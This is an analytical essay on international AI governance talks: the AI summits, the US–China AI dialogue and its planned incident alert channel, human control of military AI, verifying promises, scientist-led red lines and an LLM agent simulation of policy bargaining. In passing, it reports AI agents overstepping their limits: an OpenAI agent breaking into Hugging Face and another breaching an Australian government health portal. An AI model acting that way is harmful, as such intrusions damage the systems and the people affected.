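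A government may also sign in good faith and then fail to win approval at home, which Putnam called involuntary defection. In the United States, a treaty needs the support of two-thirds of the senators present, the same share needed to override a veto. A president can avoid that vote by making an informal agreement, but the next president can drop it just as easily.

### From Bletchley Park to New Delhi

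Since 2023, governments have held four large summits on AI. None produced a binding agreement, but the stated aims changed a good deal.

| Summit | Main subject of the joint statement | Who signed |
|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | Serious and possibly catastrophic risks from frontier models | 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union |
| Seoul, May 2024 | Safety, innovation and inclusion | 27 countries and the European Union signed the ministers' statement; China did not |
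| Paris, February 2025 | Wider access, sustainability and work | About 60 countries, including China; the United States and Britain did not |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | Development and the spread of AI's benefits | More than 80 countries, including the United States, Britain and China |

In Seoul, ministers agreed to work on thresholds above which a model's risks would be severe, and to return to the subject in Paris. The Paris statement contained none. Trump's return to office three weeks earlier explains only part of the change, because in 2024 the French government had already planned its "AI Action Summit" with safety as one subject among several.

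Development is also easier for most governments to defend at home. The government of a country with no frontier developer gains little politically from limits on frontier models, but it can offer voters investment and cheaper access to AI. As more of these countries joined the talks, more win-sets came to overlap on development than on any other subject.

The two countries that declined to sign in Paris gave nearly opposite reasons. US Vice President JD Vance told the summit that excessive regulation could kill a growing industry, and warned other countries against working with authoritarian governments on AI. Britain complained that the statement lacked practical detail on global governance and did not deal adequately with national security. Some critics thought Britain was following the United States, which the British government denied. If Britain's stated reasons were the real ones, the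 French hosts could not easily have won both signatures, because firmer terms on governance would have pleased Britain but annoyed the United States.

The United States did sign the declaration at the New Delhi summit, although Michael Kratsios, a White House adviser, said there that his government rejected global governance of AI. Signing was consistent with that position because the declaration was voluntary and put no limits on any developer, so Trump's supporters at home lost nothing by it.

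### The US–China dialogue

American and Chinese officials held a first round of formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024, under President Biden. Reuters reported a new dialogue on 21 July 2026, according to Asia Times (2026). Chinese state media and commentators said Washington had asked for the new talks because it feared China was gaining the upper hand. China had formed AI partnerships with 28 countries in July 2026.

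On 23 September, the day before Trump received Xi in Washington, Senator Maria Cantwell and 16 colleagues urged Trump to negotiate a formal agreement. They asked for standards on developing and testing models, human control of autonomous systems, and "technological verification" that each side was keeping its word, in a letter quoted in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell & Colleagues Push Trump To Negotiate AI Guardrails With Xi Jinping*. The letter showed that part of the Senate would welcome a strong deal, but 17 senators are far short of the 67 who might have to ratify one. Trump had posted that AI would be a big topic at the summit but that he wanted "to leave it exactly where it is", according to Mint's *US-China set up SI Dialogue to discuss AI incidents*.

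The governments announced the result separately, and *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both texts. The White House announced a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", with the next exchange "by November 2026". The next day China's State Council announced a "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", with the next exchange "in November 2026". Both governments said they would discuss the technology's risks and benefits and set up a channel to warn each other about incidents.

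The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) reports that, according to the White House, Xi had agreed to use Trump's term, "super intelligence". China's own text, however, kept "AI". The choice of name has no practical effect, and each government could use the one its home audience preferred.

The two governments differ more seriously about who else should take part in governing AI. China's foreign ministry called the dialogue an "important pathway" and wants the United Nations to have a central role, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*. Trump opposes what he calls "globalist regulation". A channel between the two governments is one of the few arrangements that fit both positions. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks the September results may already be close to the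 most the relationship allows, according to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*.

### What the alert channel would need

Neither announcement defined an incident or set a deadline for reporting one. In mid-November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that public statements still did not explain who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

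Experts interviewed by VOA suggested different thresholds for an alert. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, thought one might follow when an autonomous agent broke into websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected the two sides to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face would probably have fallen below Chan's threshold. It was close to what Triolo described, though a warning would be of little use unless the victim or the agent's developer was in the other country.

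Triolo also pointed out that each government would first need a domestic system requiring large AI companies to report serious incidents. Congress has passed no such requirement for frontier developers, and California's SB 53 defines an incident narrowly. The US government could therefore promise China a prompt warning and fail to give one because nobody had told it about the accident. The FRONTIER Act's reporting duty would help, so American legislators who care little about diplomacy may still determine how useful the channel is.

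### Did the November exchange take place?

Trump and Xi discussed AI when they met in Shenzhen on 19 November, on the sidelines of a Pacific economic summit. On 10 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had said that the meeting would advance the dialogue. He expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). In the Chinese account, carried in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), Xi asked for closer coordination against AI's safety risks and said that AI must always remain under human control.

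Whether this was the promised exchange depends on what the governments meant by the phrase. The Korea Times had taken it to mean the leaders' meeting itself, in which case the governments kept to the schedule. If they meant a working session in which officials compared incidents and testing methods, it is unclear whether one took place. Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says* mentions an earlier meeting between Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng to create the dialogue, but no working session in Shenzhen.

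The most definite result came from Bessent afterwards. He told CNBC that the presidents had agreed "humans should always be involved in any military decisions" made by AI, as AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports. He added that AI should not be autonomous for "major military actions". This second version is much weaker, because it would let a system act alone in a minor engagement. Neither government included the agreement in a written statement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, so there is no official text to settle which version the leaders meant.

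Frudd (2026), in *Bessent*, reports that Trump described the outcome as "joint guardrails" and told Fox News that both leaders wanted "moderate regulations". His tone was warmer than in September. He also said he would not accept rules that destroyed "trillions of dollars of value", which leaves him free to reject almost anything costly.

Bessent's remarks could also make the alert channel harder to use. He blamed AI-based attacks on Chinese models and said American laboratories were the best defence. But an OpenAI agent had broken into Hugging Face with hundreds of others, and Australia later said an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal. If Washington publicly denies that American models cause such incidents, its officials will find it awkward to report one to Beijing.

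### Chips and a divided administration

Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department restricted China's remote access to advanced chips. Mint reports that the Treasury and the National Security Council had directed and written the rule, and that Bessent had publicly criticised the Commerce Department for leaving a company connected to the Nvidia scandal off a trade blacklist.

On Putnam's theory, divisions of this kind should limit what Trump can offer, but they may also have improved his position with Xi. Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the investment bank Natixis, thinks Beijing saw that rivalries within the administration were driving the new restrictions, which gave it a reason to stay close to the president. In The Straits Times article *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*, she said China should negotiate with the friendlier members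 of Trump's team and avoid reviving its own controls on rare earths, metals that manufacturers need for electronics. Xi did give Trump an unusually warm welcome, but the governments announced no major breakthrough, so it is hard to say what Trump gained from any improvement in his position.

Chips are also the most obvious thing the United States could offer in exchange for Chinese promises on safety. If Congress passed the AI OVERWATCH Act, the president could no longer offer the most powerful ones. China might concede less for chips than supporters of such a trade hope. Bessent said the Nvidia H200, the best chip China can buy under licence, had attracted few Chinese orders because China was building its own supply.

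### Talks among scientists

Scientists can explore terms that their governments are not ready to discuss, because their proposals commit no one. The International Dialogues on AI Safety, which began in Britain in October 2023, have brought together Western researchers such as Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell and Chinese researchers such as Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin. In Beijing in March 2024, the participants proposed red lines for AI systems. Among other things, a system should not copy or improve itself without human approval, help people build weapons of mass destruction, or carry out serious cyberattacks on its own. In Venice that September, they asked governments to fund research on verifying that developers had kept to such limits.

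A newer example is the World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026). Zeng Yi of Renmin University in Beijing and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge led the project, with contributors from Alibaba, Baidu, Tencent and Huawei and from European organisations such as SaferAI. The paper assesses how well 24 countries had prepared for frontier risks, using 22 indicators and information published by the end of August. Most countries did fairly well on institutions but badly on verification and accountability. Fewer than 30 percent had stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses, the same gap that Triolo sees behind the alert channel.

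The conference is Chinese-led, most of the writers came from Chinese institutions, and no American frontier laboratory is among the contributors. The project also left out military uses, the subject of the one agreement Bessent reported from Shenzhen. The project is therefore better evidence that Chinese companies and researchers will discuss loss of control in public than that Chinese and American experts agree.

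The influence of such talks on governments is hard to trace. Xi's insistence on human control resembles the scientists' red lines, but the Chinese government had already used the phrase in October 2023, the month of the first dialogue. The scientists have done more to supply details, listing specific dangers and calling for verification more than two years before the senators wrote to Trump. If negotiators in the official dialogue get as far as defining an incident, they will be able to work from the scientists' drafts.

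### Checking a rival's promise

How easily one government can check another's promise depends mainly on what was promised. Both governments can see whether a company has released a model. A promise to warn about accidents is partly checkable, since a government that suffers damage may later discover that the other side knew. Limits on training are harder to check, although large training runs need thousands of chips and a lot of electricity, so inspectors could count the chips or measure the power use. The promise to keep humans in charge of military decisions is probably the hardest to check, because a commander could let the same system act alone by changing a setting.

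The Chinese and American militaries both have reasons to want that option. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that China's military wants AI to speed up its decisions so it can act before an opponent. He also warned that commanders under pressure could come to rely on a machine's recommendations unless governments specify which decisions humans must make. The American defence secretary had announced plans in September for an Autonomous Warfare Command.

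Even a fairly accurate inspection method could cause trouble between suspicious governments. Suppose, with invented figures, that inspectors monitor electricity use and chip activity to look for forbidden training runs. Their method flags 90 percent of forbidden runs and 5 percent of permitted ones, and one run in 100 is forbidden. Out of 10,000 runs, it would flag 90 of the 100 forbidden ones and 495 of the 9,900 permitted ones. Only about 15 percent of the flagged runs would be forbidden, so a government that treated every flag as proof of cheating would usually be wrong.

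The inspectors would have to look more closely at the run, and might learn commercial or military secrets. Anthropic and METR faced a similar conflict over redactions, but Anthropic chose METR and set most of the terms. Washington and Beijing would have to find an inspector they both trusted, or build equipment that could show whether a run was allowed without revealing anything else about it. Each would also want to be sure the other had not tampered with the equipment.

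### A simulation with AI agents

*GPS-BENCH* (Le, Bui and colleagues, 2026) used AI agents to study how companies and governments respond to policy. The researchers collected 1,233 laws, orders and other policy documents. For 679 cases, human annotators recorded which actors each policy affected, what those actors did and whether the policy helped or harmed them.

In the simulation, each agent is a language model that plays one actor, such as a group of chipmakers or the US executive. It receives that actor's history, compiled from dated public records such as votes, company filings and lobbying disclosures, and each agent sees different evidence. An agent can propose a joint action to another, explaining what it offers, what it needs in return and why both would do better together than alone.

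One run concerned the October 2022 American controls on chip exports to China. The agent playing the US executive would have tightened the controls if it had acted alone. The chipmakers' agent offered it data on China's ability to make substitutes and asked for faster licences and legal protection for chips that met the rules. The executive's agent then committed to adjusting the thresholds instead.

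In simulations with 13 actors, the agents committed to 77 coalitions, none of which included both an American and a Chinese actor. When Le and colleagues told the agents to work across that divide, 37 of 72 coalitions included both. The researchers attribute the difference to their instruction and treat the division as a strong default that an instruction can override.

The simulation is weak evidence about real governments. A language model is trained on a lot of text about rivalry between the United States and China, so its agents may reproduce that rivalry even if real officials would bargain differently. The instruction changed the result from 0 to 51 percent, but a president cannot remove his government's distrust by telling it to cooperate. The agents also risked nothing by committing to a coalition, while a real official who supported one could lose an election or a job. That official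 would also have to win over factions at home, which the simulation does not reproduce in any detail.

The public records have gaps in the areas most important to this subject. Le and colleagues acknowledge that such records cover lobbying and public statements better than private negotiations, and that many of their documents are American. Bessent's talks with He Lifeng, for example, would have left few public documents for an agent to read.

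In their main tests, the researchers scored predictions of whether a policy would pass, whom it would affect and whether it would help or harm them, but did not score coalitions for accuracy. For predictions of help or harm, one model considering all the actors together scored 0.77 on a scale from 0 to 1. Separate agents scored 0.65, and three rounds of communication raised that only to 0.70. Splitting the problem among agents made these predictions worse, though it produced a more detailed account of how actors might interact.

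The researchers could compare one simulated coalition with real events. Agents playing Nvidia and Microsoft each proposed working together on a federal programme to give researchers computing power. Both companies did contribute to the programme, but they made separate commitments, as did four others, and the records contain no evidence of a deal between the two.

### Three settings compared

Negotiations over AI work differently in a legislature, among laboratories and between governments.

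| | Legislatures | Laboratories | Governments |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Who must consent** | A majority, and anyone else able to block the bill | Each laboratory that joins | Each government that joins, and the factions at home it depends on |
| **What they can trade** | Safety rules, preemption and concessions on other subjects | Access for evaluators, shared research and matching pauses, as far as competition law allows | Warnings, testing methods, chips, minerals and tariffs |
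| **How secret the talks are** | Members often draft in private, but the text and the votes are public | Mostly secret; companies choose what to publish | Mostly secret; leaders can leave a promise unwritten |
| **Who enforces** | Agencies, attorneys general and courts | Rivals, customers and investors, mainly through reputation | The other governments, by retaliating |
| **How a party leaves** | A company must leave the market or win in court | It changes its policy, or quietly stops complying | It gives notice under a treaty, or ignores an informal promise |
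| **How terms change** | Legislators pass another law, or an agency uses powers they gave it | Each company rewrites its own policy; joint terms need new talks | Governments negotiate again |

The main difference is that a statute binds people who opposed it, while a pact among laboratories or governments binds only those who join. Suppose, again with invented figures, that five parties will accept safety rules up to a strictness of 2, 4, 5, 7 and 9 respectively on a ten-point scale. If a majority can bind everyone, the three parties that accept a rule of 5 can impose it on the other two. If a rule binds only those who join, all five can join a rule of 2, or three can adopt a rule of 5 without the other two.

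The rule may have been needed most for those two. The outsiders can also make the pact harder for members to keep, since a laboratory that slows down may lose customers to one that never joined. This is why the AI summits needed undemanding terms to attract so many signatures.

Pacts can be faster and easier to agree on than statutes. Six companies signed the White House accord 17 days after Amodei published his first essay, whereas Congress had still not passed a frontier safety law six months after the June draft. A statute is valuable because it is binding, but this also gives the parties it would bind a strong incentive to block it, while a company that dislikes a pact can stay out.

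The European Union falls between a legislature and a pact. Its member governments chose to join, but by joining they accepted that a large enough majority could outvote them. France, Germany and Italy therefore needed a fourth country to block the AI Act. The United States and China have accepted no such rule, and neither is likely to accept one for a technology it considers vital to its security. An American statute could bind every laboratory in the country, including any that refused to sign a pact, but it would bind a Chinese developer such as DeepSeek only in its dealings with the American market.
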